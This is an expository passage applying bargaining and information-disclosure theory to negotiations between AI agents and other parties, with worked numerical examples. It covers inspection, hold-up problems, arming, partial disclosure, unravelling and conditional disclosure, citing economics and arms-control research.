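Suppose A and B instead follow a rule that divides the surplus equally. If both know B's type, each gets 10 more than it expects from conflict, so a weak B gets 30 and a strong B gets 70. Without inspection, the rule can only use averages. At q = 0.8, the average payoff from conflict is 52 for B and 28 for A, so the rule gives 62 to B and 38 to A. A and both types of B prefer this to conflict.

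| q = 0.8 | Weak B | Strong B | A on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's final offer, no inspection | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| A's final offer, inspection | 20 | 60 | 48 |
| Equal split, no inspection | 62 | 62 | 38 |
| Equal split, inspection | 30 | 70 | 38 |

A weak B loses heavily from inspection under both procedures, but different parties gain. When A makes the final offer, the weak B's rent came out of A's share, so A recovers it after inspection. Under the equal split, the rent came from strong Bs, who accepted the terms of an average B. With inspection, each weak B loses 32 units and each strong B gains 8. Strong Bs are four times as common, so the average payoffs to A and B stay the same. A developer deciding whether to make its agent inspectable before knowing the agent's strength should therefore expect to lose 8 units if A makes the final offer and nothing under the equal split.

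At q = 0.5, the equal split cannot prevent fighting without inspection. A strong B would refuse its share of 50. Only a weak B would accept, and A would rather fight a weak B and get 60 than settle for 50. With inspection, the rule gives each side 50 on average, 10 more than if they always fought.

Under the equal split, strong Bs want A to see their type, and weak Bs want to pass for strong ones. If strong Bs can prove their strength at no cost, A will conclude that any B offering no proof is weak, so a weak B may lose its rent even if it refuses inspection. This pressure on weak Bs is weaker when A makes the final offer, since a strong B then gets 60 whether or not it proves anything. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies a broad class of such cases, in which the party that receives the evidence sets the terms and no type gains by revealing itself fully. Full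 revelation is then only one of many possible equilibria, and in others the informed party reveals part of its information or none.

### Investment before the bargain

The example so far treats B's strength as fixed, but parties often choose how much to invest in a deal or prepare for a fight. They make these choices with the later bargain in mind, so inspection may change which types exist as well as the terms each type gets.

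*Two-sided Unobservable Investment, Bargaining, and Efficiency* (Akçay, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2016) gives the example of a technology company that may buy a search algorithm and can first invest in connecting it to its own products. Suppose the algorithm is worth 50 to the buyer without this investment and 100 with it, the investment costs 20, and the seller has no other use for the algorithm. Investing would create a net gain of 30. But if the seller can see what the algorithm is worth to the buyer and makes the final offer, it will charge 100 after the investment, leaving the buyer 20 worse off than if it had not invested. The buyer therefore does not invest, and pays 50. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

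Hiding the buyer's valuation does not necessarily help the buyer. Krähmer (2024), in *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, analysed a model of this kind. With the numbers above, the seller cannot always charge the same price in equilibrium. If it always charged 50, the buyer would always prepare, and the seller would do better to charge 100. If it always charged 100, the buyer would never prepare, and the seller would do better to charge 50. In equilibrium the buyer prepares half the time and the seller charges 100 with probability 0.6. A prepared buyer gets a rent of 50 when the price is 50, so its average rent is 20, which only covers the cost of preparing. On average the buyer ends up with 0 and the seller with 50, just as they would if the seller could see everything.

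Secrecy helps more when each increase in the probability of success costs more than the last. For example, the buyer might choose the probability f that its preparation works, at a cost of 20f + 37.5f². If the price is 50, the buyer's best choice is f = 0.4. Charging 100 would then earn the seller only 40 on average, so it keeps the price at 50. The buyer's average rent is 20 and its investment costs 14, leaving it with 6. No other level of investment would create more total value. Krähmer proved that whenever costs rise in this way, privacy makes the buyer better off and increases total welfare compared with public valuations.

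The bargaining procedure also matters. In *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem* (Gul, 2001), the seller makes all the offers but can quickly make another if the buyer refuses. Because the seller cannot see the investment, it cannot charge more in response to a larger one, and with little time between offers, a high price does not delay trade for long. The buyer therefore keeps almost all of the benefit from any extra investment and invests efficiently. But the seller still receives all of the surplus, because it can predict roughly how much the buyer will invest and set its prices accordingly. The seller thus benefits from not seeing the investment, since an inspection that let it charge for each improvement would remove the buyer's reason to invest.

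Revealing how much a party invested differs from revealing what the investment achieved. In *Information and the hold‐up problem*, Hermalin and Katz (2009) found conditions under which a seller that can observe the buyer's investment is worse off, while the buyer is better off and total surplus falls. When the seller can see the investment, the buyer has a reason to invest less, because a smaller investment brings a lower price. When the seller cannot see it, the price does not depend on it, so the buyer invests more. The seller expects this and charges more. They also found conditions under which observation raises investment and welfare.

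Condorelli and Szentes (2020), in *Information Design in the Hold-up Problem*, let the buyer choose, at no cost, any probability distribution for its valuation between 0 and 1. The seller sees the distribution but not the resulting valuation, and names a price. Let π be the most the seller can expect to earn. The best distribution for the buyer, given π, makes the chance that it will pay a price p equal to π/p for every p between π and 1. Every such price earns the seller p × π/p = π, so it has no reason to charge more than π, and at that price the buyer always buys. The buyer's valuation averages π + π ln(1/π), and after paying π it keeps

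π ln(1/π).

The buyer's payoff is largest at π = 1/e, where the buyer and seller each get 1/e, or about 0.37. If the seller saw the buyer's valuation, it would charge exactly that amount and the buyer would get nothing. *Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing* (2016), an earlier version of the model, also covers a seller that sees neither the distribution nor the valuation. That seller charges 1, and the buyer again gets nothing. The buyer therefore does best when the seller knows the distribution its valuation is drawn from but not the valuation itself. An AI developer in this position would want to reveal how it trained its agent but hide how capable the agent turned out to be.

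However, the buyer's pursuit of rent wastes about 26 percent of the surplus of 1 that buyer and seller could have shared if the buyer had chosen the highest valuation. Skrzypacz (2004), in *Bargaining under Asymmetric Information and the Hold-up Problem*, describes a similar waste, in which parties choose investments that make them harder to read even though these reduce the total surplus. Private information about what a party could get without a deal also has mixed effects. Goldlücke (2011), in *Investments as Signals of Outside Options*, studied a seller that invests visibly in a specialised product while hiding how much it could earn on its own. The seller invests more to look as if it has a good alternative. But the buyer sometimes suspects a bluff and makes a low offer, and the deal fails if the seller's alternative really is good.

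Private information may also do less harm when parties choose their types. Under the best rule in Myerson and Satterthwaite's uniform example, a buyer with a valuation below 1/4 never trades. Akçay and colleagues note that nobody would invest in a valuation that never leads to a trade. In their model, both sides invest secretly and a broker applies the best available trading rule. Beliefs that would make trade inefficient cannot hold in equilibrium, because they imply that some parties made pointless investments. In a market like this, there would be no bargaining failure for inspection to fix.

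### Arming before the bargain

Investing in a search algorithm creates value, while investing in weapons mainly redistributes it. If settlement terms depend on each party's strength, a procedure that makes settlement more likely can also give parties more reason to become stronger.

In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) modelled two players who secretly decide whether to arm and then bargain. Suppose they dispute 100 units and war destroys 20. Equally strong players each win half the time, an armed player beats an unarmed one 80 percent of the time, and arming reduces a player's payoff by 9. An armed player can expect 64 from fighting an unarmed one, so it demands that much, and an unarmed player accepts the remaining 36. Two unarmed players share equally, while two armed players make incompatible demands and fight, for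 an average of 40 each.

If each player arms with probability one half, an armed player expects 52 and an unarmed one 43. The difference equals the cost of arming, so this is an equilibrium. War occurs when both are armed, which happens a quarter of the time.

Suppose the players can now tell each other how strong they are before they make demands, and this lets one in ten armed pairs settle at 50 each. There would be less war if players armed as often as before. But the chance of settling makes arming more attractive, so they arm more often, until the higher risk of meeting another armed player cancels the benefit at about 56 percent. The chance of war then rises to 28 percent. Meirowitz and colleagues proved that direct talks that reduce war at any given level of arming always increase it overall, provided that armed players have a large enough advantage and arming is neither too cheap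 nor too expensive.

A mediator avoids this problem by withholding some of what it learns. Each player reports its strength to the mediator in confidence. When an armed player faces an unarmed one, the mediator usually proposes 64 for the armed player and 36 for the unarmed one, but sometimes it proposes an equal split. It also proposes an equal split to some armed pairs, so an armed player offered one cannot tell whether its opponent is weak, and accepts. In the example, an unarmed player facing an armed one gets 50 instead of 36 about 9 percent of the time. This makes staying unarmed more attractive, so players arm 44 percent of the time and the chance of war falls to 17 percent.

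Meirowitz and colleagues leave the effect of military inspections to future research, but the example extends to them easily. Suppose each player can see the other's strength once both have decided whether to arm, and that they always settle, at 64 and 36 if only one is armed and at 50 each if they are equally strong. Arming then gains a player 14 units whatever the other does, and costs 9. Both arm and no one fights, but each ends up with 41, and their combined payoff is lower than in any of the other three cases.

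| | Chance that a player arms | Chance of war | Average payoff after the cost of arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 43.0 |
| Direct talks | 56% | 28% | 42.2 |
| Mediator | 44% | 17% | 44.3 |
| Visible strength | 100% | 0% | 41.0 |

If neither player armed, each would get 50. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the players could solve it with programs that read each other and commit each player to stay unarmed only if the other does. But the players would have to make that agreement before arming and be able to check that the other kept it, so inspection that begins after a dispute has started is too late.

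Visibility can also encourage arming by exposing weakness. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), a strong country, A, decides whether to attack a weaker one, B, which may secretly have tried to acquire advanced weapons. Some leaders of A would never attack and some always would, while opportunists attack only if they think B is probably unarmed. Inspections are cheap and always accurate. If their findings always became known, an opportunist would attack any unarmed B, so B would always try to arm unless weapons were very expensive. If B refuses inspection, an opportunist can't be sure whether B is armed. This gives B some protection, so B may try to arm less often.

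Every type of A prefers not to inspect B when weapons are fairly expensive, but not so expensive that B would go without them under inspection. When weapons are cheaper, ambiguity prevents less arming and some opportunists prefer inspection. B may prefer it too, because without inspection some opportunists attack an armed B by mistake. Baliga and Sjöström cite reports that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. Inspection causes harm in this model because A cannot commit to sparing a B that turns out to be unarmed. The harm might disappear if B could first verify such a commitment in A's policy.

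### Whether these rents deserve protection

One objection is that a weak B has no claim to the 40 units it loses. It gets them only because A mistakes it for a stronger party, and inspection corrects the mistake. Under the equal split, each strong B also loses 8 units to this error because it cannot prove its strength, and its complaint seems at least as good as the weak B's.

This is a reasonable argument against treating informational rents as an entitlement, but it does not show that A deserves the money. At q = 0.8, A gains 8 units on average from inspection because it has the right to make the final offer and would do well in a fight with a weak B. Neither is an obvious reason for A to have more. Societies sometimes decide that terms should not depend on revealed facts. Ali and colleagues mention a 2008 US law that bars health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. Congress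 was concerned that allowing people to disclose their results would in effect force them to do so.

Even if the weak B deserves nothing, it can refuse to take part. At q = 0.5, inspection creates 10 units on average, which A could use to pay B for agreeing. At q = 0.8, inspection creates nothing, so a B that does not yet know its type expects to lose exactly what A expects to gain, and any payment large enough to win its consent would leave A no better off. Voluntary agreements should therefore be easier to reach where inspection prevents conflict than where it only moves money. This is reassuring, although a party with enough leverage might impose inspection anyway.

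Rents, deserved or not, also affect what parties do before they bargain. An unarmed player sometimes gets an equal split from the mediator because its weakness is hidden, and this rent keeps it from arming. The case for protecting investment is less uniform, because in some hold-up models the rent only offsets the cost of investing, and in others pursuing the rent wastes part of the surplus. These concerns about arming and investment don't apply to agents whose strength is already fixed and who will not bargain again, unless future parties learn from how those agents were treated.

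A party may be able to keep useful rents without the conflicts that hidden information causes. Nguyen and Tan (2019), in *Information control in the hold-up problem*, distinguish private information that gives a party a reason to invest from private information that makes deals fail. They found that removing the second kind need not weaken the incentive to invest, though this would require revealing some facts about a party while keeping others hidden.

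## Revealing part of the information

Partial disclosure means proving that one's type lies in some set without revealing which member of the set it is. For example, B might prove that it expects at least 40 from a conflict without revealing the exact figure. This could give A enough information to avoid the conflict and still leave B some of its informational rent. But a well-known argument in economics suggests that a party cannot keep part of its information private, because the other side will assume the worst about anything it withholds.

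### Why silence can force everyone to reveal

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose a seller has a good that costs it nothing to supply. A buyer values the good at 1 (the low type), 2 (middle) or 3 (high), with equal probability, and can prove its valuation for free. They have agreed to split the gains equally, so the price is half the valuation the buyer proves. If the buyer proves nothing, the price is half the average valuation the seller expects.

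If every buyer stayed silent, the average valuation would be 2 and the price 1. The low buyer would do better to prove its valuation and pay 0.5. That would leave only the middle and high buyers silent. Their valuations average 2.5, so the price for silent buyers would rise to 1.25. The middle buyer would then do better to prove its valuation and pay 1. Only the high buyer would remain silent, and its silence would reveal its valuation. Economists call this process unravelling.

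The argument assumes that the buyer has proof that costs nothing to show, and that the seller knows this, draws the right conclusion from silence, and can respond to small differences in the evidence. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that unravelling can stop if the listener has only a few possible actions, such as buying or not buying. The maker of an excellent product may not mind if customers confuse it with a merely good one, as long as they buy. Similarly, if A can only attack or back down, B only has to prove that it is strong enough to make A back down.

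Another premise, more important for bargaining, is that whenever the seller treats several types alike, at least one of them gains by separating itself from the rest. This was true under the equal split, but it fails if the seller names the price after seeing the evidence. Full disclosure then leaves the buyer with nothing, so no buyer has a reason to start the chain. As Glode and colleagues note, the informed party sets the price in Grossman's model and everyone takes the price as given in Milgrom's, so neither model covers an informed party that must accept or reject a final offer.

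Unravelling can fail even when the seller doesn't make every offer. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali and colleagues consider a lottery that decides which side makes the final offer. The buyer's evidence matters only if the seller wins the lottery, and in that case full disclosure still gains the buyer nothing.

### One question to the buyer

Suppose the seller makes the final offer. Without any evidence, the seller would earn 1 by charging 1, since every buyer would accept. At a price of 2, it would sell two times in three and earn 4/3 on average. At a price of 3, it would sell one time in three and earn 1 on average, so it charges 2. The high buyer gains 1, which is 1/3 on average across all buyers, and the middle buyer gains nothing. The low buyer does not buy, which wastes 1/3 on average.

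If the buyer proves its exact valuation, the seller charges that amount. Every trade takes place, but the seller gets the whole average surplus of 2, and the high buyer loses its rent.

Now suppose the buyer reveals only whether its valuation is at least 2. If the valuation is lower, the seller charges 1. Otherwise, the seller faces middle and high buyers in equal numbers. A price of 2 sells to both and earns 2, while a price of 3 sells only to the high buyers and earns an average of 1.5, so the seller keeps the price at 2. Every trade takes place, and each type of buyer is as well off as it was without evidence. The seller's average rises to (2/3 × 2) + (1/3 × 1) = 5/3.

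This disclosure passes the weaker test of bargaining power, since no type loses, but the seller again takes all of the recovered surplus.

The result also depends on which question the buyer answers.

| What the buyer proves | Prices | Seller | Low, middle, high buyer | Buyer on average | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Whether its valuation is at least 2 | 1 or 2 | 5/3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
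| Whether its valuation is 3 | 1 or 3 | 5/3 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Whether its valuation is 2 | 2 or 3 | 5/3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Its exact valuation | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking whether the valuation is 3 moves the rent from the high buyer to the middle one, assuming the seller charges the remaining buyers 1, which earns it as much as charging 2. Asking whether the valuation is 2 is worse, because it leaves the low and high buyers in one group. The seller charges that group 3, so the low buyer still cannot trade and the high buyer loses its rent. A vague answer can therefore harm the buyer as much as a precise one.

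These are the only five ways to sort three valuations into groups without using chance, and none of them gives the buyer more than 1/3 on average.

### Sorting buyers at random

Randomizing what the seller learns makes better outcomes possible. Suppose a third party knows the buyer's valuation and tells the seller only which of two groups the buyer is in. The third party puts every buyer with a low valuation in the first group and tosses a fair coin to place each buyer with a middle or high valuation.

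The first group contains two thirds of all buyers. Half of them are low, a quarter middle and a quarter high. Per buyer, a price of 1 earns the seller 1, a price of 2 earns 2 × 1/2 = 1, and a price of 3 earns 3/4, so the seller is willing to charge 1. Putting slightly fewer middle and high buyers in this group would make 1 strictly the best price. The second group contains middle and high buyers in equal numbers, and the seller charges them 2.

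The seller's average is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 2) = 4/3, the same as with no information, so the buyer gets all of the recovered surplus. The middle buyer now gains 1/2 on average and the high buyer 3/2, which makes the buyer's overall average 2/3.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, considered every way of giving a seller extra information about its buyers. Three limits always apply:

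- the buyer gets at least 0, because it can refuse to buy;
- the seller gets at least what it would earn without the information, because it can ignore what it learns;
- the two together get no more than the total gains from trade.

They proved that for every division within these limits, there is a way of sorting buyers that achieves it. In the example, the seller can end up with anything from 4/3 to 2. To share the recovered 1/3 equally, the third party could toss a coin, tell the seller the result, and use the random sorting on heads and the plain question on tails. The seller would then average 3/2 and the buyer 1/2.

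Some possible outcomes are bad for everyone. Suppose the third party picks out half of the middle buyers at random and leaves all other buyers in one group. The seller charges the selected buyers 2. It earns as much from charging the others 3 as from charging them 2. If it charges them 3, no buyer gains anything and the seller still averages only 4/3. The remaining 2/3 is wasted, twice as much as with no information.

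*A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (Kuwahara, 2026) gives counterexamples to a secondary claim of the 2015 paper, that one group per price is always enough to reproduce any outcome, but confirms the main theorem.

Deciding who should sort the buyers is harder. If buyers could choose their own group, every middle and high buyer would choose the first. That group would then be the same as the whole population, and the seller would charge it 2. The 2013 version of the paper, by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, acknowledges that the third party cannot rely on buyers' reports either. A middle buyer would claim to be low and always get a price of 1.

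Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2023), in *Consumer Control and Privacy Policies*, proved that this problem is general when there are finitely many types. If buyers decide for themselves what to prove and every worthwhile trade takes place, then sorting buyers into groups without randomness could produce the same outcome. In the example, the buyer can therefore never earn more than 1/3 on average through its own disclosures.

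AI agents might get around this limit with a program that reads the buyer's private file, makes the random draw and issues a certificate for one of the groups. Titova and Zhang find that, in their own model, such randomly issued evidence allows some outcomes that ordinary evidence does not. The program would have to be limited to one run, or a buyer placed in the second group would try again.

With many types, small differences between them can replace the coin. Suppose the middle buyers' valuations differ in the third decimal place. The first group could then include only those whose last digit is even. A buyer at 2.005 would like to join but could not prove that it belongs. *From Design to Disclosure* uses this idea to show that voluntary disclosure can come as close as one likes to any average payoffs that a third party could produce. However, the payoffs of individual types may differ.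 Here, a buyer at 2.004 would pay about 1 and a buyer at 2.005 about 2, and neither would see a fair reason for the difference.

### Partial disclosure before a conflict

Glode and colleagues proved that if the seller would otherwise set a price that prevents some worthwhile trades, the informed buyer's best plan always reveals part of its information but never all of it, and every worthwhile trade takes place. This holds in their main model, where the buyer's valuation can be anything within a range. The buyer decides what kind of evidence it will show before it learns its valuation, and the evidence cannot depend on chance. The seller then makes a final offer. The seller's own valuation may rise with the buyer's, as long as trade that is worthwhile at one buyer valuation is not harmful at a higher one.

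The proof repeats the step that worked in the three-valuation example. If the seller would charge 2 anyway, learning that the buyer's valuation is at least 2 gives it no reason to charge more, because buyers below 2 were already refusing. Buyers below 2 can therefore reveal that they are below 2 without raising the price for the others. The seller then offers them a lower price, and if that price is still too high for some of them, the same step works again.

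If there are only two types and evidence cannot depend on chance, an agent can only stay silent or disclose everything, which is why B had no compromise available in the earlier 100-unit example. Suppose instead that B's expected payoff from conflict is equally likely to be anything between 20 and 60. Conflict still destroys 20 units, so A's expected payoff from conflict is 80 minus B's.

If A raises its offer slightly, a few more Bs accept, and A gains 20 from each fight avoided. But A also pays the increase to every B that would have accepted less. These effects balance when the offer is 20 above the weakest B's reservation value, so without evidence A offers 40 and half of all Bs fight.

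Suppose B can prove whether its reservation value is above 40. A still offers 40 to the weaker half of Bs but now offers 60 to the stronger half, and every B accepts. The weaker Bs get the same as before, while the stronger ones get 60 instead of the average of 50 they would get from fighting.

| What B proves | Chance of conflict | A on average | B on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 45 | 45 |
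| Which half of the range it is in | 0% | 50 | 50 |
| Which quarter of the range it is in | 0% | 55 | 45 |
| Its exact reservation value | 0% | 60 | 40 |

Revealing the half removes all conflict, leaves no type worse off and, on average, splits the recovered surplus equally between A and B. This holds even though B's secret is its strength, the kind of secret that makes war hardest to avoid. Anything more that B reveals only moves units to A.

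How precisely B must disclose its position depends on how much conflict would destroy. A offers enough to satisfy everyone in a group only if the group is no wider than that amount. If conflict destroyed 5 units instead of 20, B would need to reveal which eighth of the range it was in, and it would average 42.5. Partial disclosure therefore protects B best when conflict would destroy a lot. Glode and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the seller's own valuation lies inside the buyer's range. Trade with a buyer just above the seller's valuation creates almost no surplus, and the buyer's best disclosure plan becomes infinitely precise near that point.

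### What voluntary disclosure can guarantee

These gains require evidence that can be vague. *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2023) compares buyers who can prove that their valuation lies in any interval containing it with buyers who can only reveal everything or nothing. When there is a single seller, the all-or-nothing choice never leaves any buyer better off than having no evidence. Let p be the price the seller charges buyers who disclose nothing. Every buyer whose valuation is above p stays silent, because full disclosure would leave it with no surplus. The seller therefore has no reason to set p below the price it would charge if buyers had no evidence.

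When buyers can prove that their valuation lies within an interval, there is an equilibrium in which almost every type gains and none loses. Cruder evidence can also help some buyers without harming others, as when a student card gets its holder a discount without the seller raising the price for everyone else. In the three-valuation example, the low buyer could use all-or-nothing evidence to trade, but it would pay its full valuation and so gain nothing.

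Having more than one counterpart to choose from also helps. In a model with two competing sellers, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman let the buyer decide separately what to reveal to each. A buyer that strongly prefers one seller hides this from its favourite and proves it to the rival. The rival cuts its price as far as it can, which limits what the favourite can charge. Under fairly standard assumptions about preferences, there is an equilibrium in which every type of buyer pays less than it would if each seller charged everyone the same price, even though the buyer can only reveal its preferences to a seller fully or not at all.

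This does not guarantee a good outcome, because full revelation is still a possible equilibrium. In the three-valuation example, it occurs if the seller assumes that any buyer has the highest valuation consistent with its evidence. A silent buyer then faces a price of 3, so buyers lose nothing by revealing everything. The high buyer ends up with 0 even though it is allowed to stay silent, and it would have had 1 if evidence did not exist.

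*From Design to Disclosure* shows how wide the range is. By its main theorem, voluntary disclosure can produce nearly every pair of average payoffs that any design of the information could produce, if three conditions hold. First, no type gains by revealing itself fully. Second, for every possible piece of evidence, the types that could show it include a "worst-case" type whose treatment none of the others would prefer to their own. Third, there is a continuum of types, or at least no type has a large probability, and small changes in the listener's beliefs don't have drastic effects. The three-valuation example fails the third condition because each type has a probability of one third.

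The theorem covers sales and also negotiations over policy, even without side payments. One side proposes a policy, and the other, whose ideal policy is private, can veto it and keep the status quo. If the second side reveals its ideal exactly, it gets a proposal that it likes no better than the status quo, so it too has reason to be vague.

The theorem allows some equilibria that are efficient and fair and others that leave the discloser worse off than if it had no evidence to show. Glode and colleagues are more optimistic. They show that if the buyer already knows its valuation when it chooses its evidence, two standard ways of excluding implausible equilibria leave only those with partial disclosure and efficient trade. But even these can leave the buyer worse off on average than having no evidence. In one of their examples, the buyer's valuation is uniform between 1 and 2, and the seller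 values the good at 0.5. Without evidence, the price is 1.25 and the buyer gains about 0.28 on average. In one of the remaining equilibria, the buyer reveals only whether its valuation is above 1.5. It pays 1.5 if so and 1 if not, and gains 0.25 on average. Revealing only whether its valuation is above 1.25 would have given it about 0.31.

Deals that cover several issues are harder still. Haghpanah and Siegel (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-Product Price Discrimination*, studied a seller with several products, across all markets that share a given set of buyer types. They found that information can give buyers the entire efficiency gain in every one of these markets only if the seller's best choice in each is to offer just its best product. So an agreement on how to share a single prize may be a poor guide to one that also settles deadlines, quality and access to resources.

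### When both sides have secrets

In the cases so far, only one side has private information, and the other sets the terms. If both sides have private information, coarse disclosure reduces the inefficiency but doesn't remove it.

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's uniform example, with both valuations between 0 and 1, the best possible rule loses about 16 percent of the gains from trade. Suppose each side first proves whether its valuation is above or below 1/2. If the buyer's valuation is above 1/2 and the seller's is below, a price of 1/2 always produces a trade. If the buyer's is below and the seller's is above, no trade would be worthwhile. But if both valuations are in the same half, the two sides face a smaller copy of the original problem, and the theorem applies again.

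These smaller copies contain a quarter of the total gains, so the loss falls to about 4 percent. Each further halving of the groups divides the loss by four. The loss reaches zero only when both sides have revealed everything.

Some types also lose from the first step. A buyer whose valuation is barely above 1/2 pays 1/2 when the seller is in the lower half, and so gains almost nothing. No other fixed price would work, since both this buyer and a seller just below 1/2 would accept only 1/2. When the seller is also in the upper half, the buyer is at the bottom of the smaller copy and never trades. Under the best rule without disclosure, it would have traded with a quarter of all sellers and gained about 0.03 on average. If this buyer knew its valuation, it would therefore refuse the arrangement, even though the total gains increase.

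### Answers that accumulate

Glode and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to private information that matters for only one transaction. It therefore doesn't cover agents that deal with each other repeatedly or whose counterparts share records, because what these agents reveal in one deal can affect later ones.

Suppose the buyer in the three-valuation example has revealed that its valuation is at least 2, and the same seller later offers it a better good. Each type values the new good at 1.5 more than the old one, so the possible valuations are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A seller that didn't know the earlier answer would charge 2.5, which every type would accept, because it would expect to earn only 2.33 from charging 3.5. A seller that remembers the answer knows that this buyer would pay at least 3.5, so it charges 3.5. The buyer therefore pays 1 more in the second deal because of an answer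 that did it no harm in the first.

A buyer that stays silent in the first deal still reveals information. If low buyers prove that they are low in order to trade, the seller can tell that a silent buyer is middle or high.

Separate answers can also add up to full disclosure. A buyer might prove to one counterpart that its valuation is at least 2 and to another that it is odd. Neither answer identifies the buyer's type, but together they show that its valuation is 3. In the conflict example, if B's answers combined to reveal its quarter of the range instead of only its half, its average payoff would fall from 50 to 45 without preventing any more fights.

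*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* shows that buyers can still get a better deal by disclosing more to a seller that already has data from their past transactions. This holds when the data do not identify the buyer's type and the buyer can tailor its evidence to what the seller already knows. But the gain is relative to disclosing nothing further to the same seller, so it does not restore what the buyer lost when the seller acquired the data. An agent that wants to protect its rents over many deals therefore needs to limit the total information it reveals, and to know what its counterparts remember and share.

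### Pressure to answer one more question

Even within a single deal, a counterpart may ask for more detail after a coarse answer. Suppose the buyer has proved that its valuation is at least 2, and the seller asks whether it is 3. The high buyer, whose valuation is 3, wants to refuse. The middle buyer, whose valuation is 2, pays 2 and gains nothing whether it answers or not. If it refuses too, the seller still faces an even mixture of the two types and charges 2. If it answers, only high buyers refuse, and the seller charges them 3. The high buyer therefore keeps its rent only if the middle buyer also refuses, even though the middle buyer gains nothing by refusing.

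Even a very small cost of secrecy ends that silence. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman proved that all buyers reveal everything in every equilibrium if doing so is free and every other message has at least some minimal cost, however small. In the example, the middle buyer answers to avoid the cost. Silence then no longer protects the high buyer, so it answers as well. In general, the lowest type in any silent group gains almost nothing from staying silent, so it reveals itself first, and the next lowest then faces the same choice. Unravelling therefore occurs again, even though the seller sets the terms.

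This matters for software because handing over a complete file may be easier than producing a narrow proof about its contents. The obvious remedy is to make the coarse answer the default and at least as easy to give as full disclosure. There is some evidence that defaults matter. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman report that many more people refused tracking by mobile apps after Apple stopped allowing it by default.

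Even if coarse answers were easy to provide, there would still be an equilibrium in which the seller treats every refusal as a sign of a high valuation. To rule that out, the buyer would need to know in advance how the seller will respond to a refusal. The seller could let the buyer verify that its policy ignores refusals, and the buyer could disclose information only if it sees such a policy.

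## Revealing information only to a counterpart that has committed

A party that wants to prove one fact often has to reveal others. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors assess its army. The inspectors would also learn where the country is vulnerable, which the other side could exploit in a sneak attack.

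The model matches the 100-unit example, with a weak point added. If the chance that B is strong is below (p_S − p_W)/(p_S − p_W + c_A + c_B), A makes an offer that a strong B refuses. Here p_S and p_W are the chances that a strong and a weak B would win, and c_A and c_B are the two agents' costs. With chances of 0.7 and 0.3 and costs of 0.1 each, the threshold is 2/3, as before.

Suppose B's weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. If A attacks the right one, A gains 5 and B loses 15. If A attacks the wrong one, A loses 8 and B loses nothing. A can attack whether or not the two sides reach a deal over the 100 units. A would lose 1.5 on average by guessing, so it does not attack unless it knows where the weak point is.

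Suppose B has a 1/4 chance of being strong. Without disclosure, A offers 20, which a weak B accepts and a strong B refuses. If a strong B opened its records, A would offer 60 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 45. A strong B therefore prefers to stay silent and fight for 60.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, B discloses everything only if A has already committed not to attack and to divide the prize according to each side's chance of winning a fight.

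| | Weak B | Strong B | A on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 20 | 60, after a fight | 65 |
| Disclosure without conditions | 5 | 45 | 75 |
| Disclosure only if A has committed | 30 | 70 | 60 |

The conditional deal prevents every fight and every attack, but it leaves A with 5 units less than it had without disclosure. It therefore does not yet settle which agent gives up value to keep the peace.

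If B could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would not need A's promise about the attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect a strong country to volunteer such proof, but when A makes the final offer, a strong B gains nothing from it unless A has also committed to a better offer. AI agents may often be unable to prove their strength without revealing their weak points. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, mentions neural networks without cleanly separated modules, whose owners might have to share all the parameters to prove anything.

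The freedom to be vague does not always help either. In another example from the earlier version, a village's warriors are camped somewhere on a mountain, and those higher up are stronger. An enemy that knows the location can land its troops nearby, while the village wants the troops to land far from home. The village may prove as much or as little about the location as it likes. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, it reveals the location only if the camp is high enough. For the remaining camps, about 62 percent of all possible ones, it keeps the location hidden and the two sides always fight, although in many of these cases both would prefer an available deal.

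### How the same problem blocks arms control

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides could save money, because the inspectors needed to prove compliance would often see too much. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, since a state can dispel that fear by admitting enough inspectors.

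In their model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. Monitoring has to be close enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the arming state can safely allow, no deal is possible. If monitoring reveals nothing of military value, some imperfect level of monitoring always supports a deal, however tempting it is to cheat.

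Their first case is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. The office that hid those programs also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors could not rule out hidden weapons without entering his palaces. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Baliga and Sjöström instead cited Saddam's wish to keep his enemies unsure whether he had such weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that post-war investigators misread a fear of exposure as a wish to deter. The two motives are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A promise not to misuse the findings would address the fear of exposure, but a ruler who depends on a bluff also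 needs a promise that nobody will attack once inspections reveal it.

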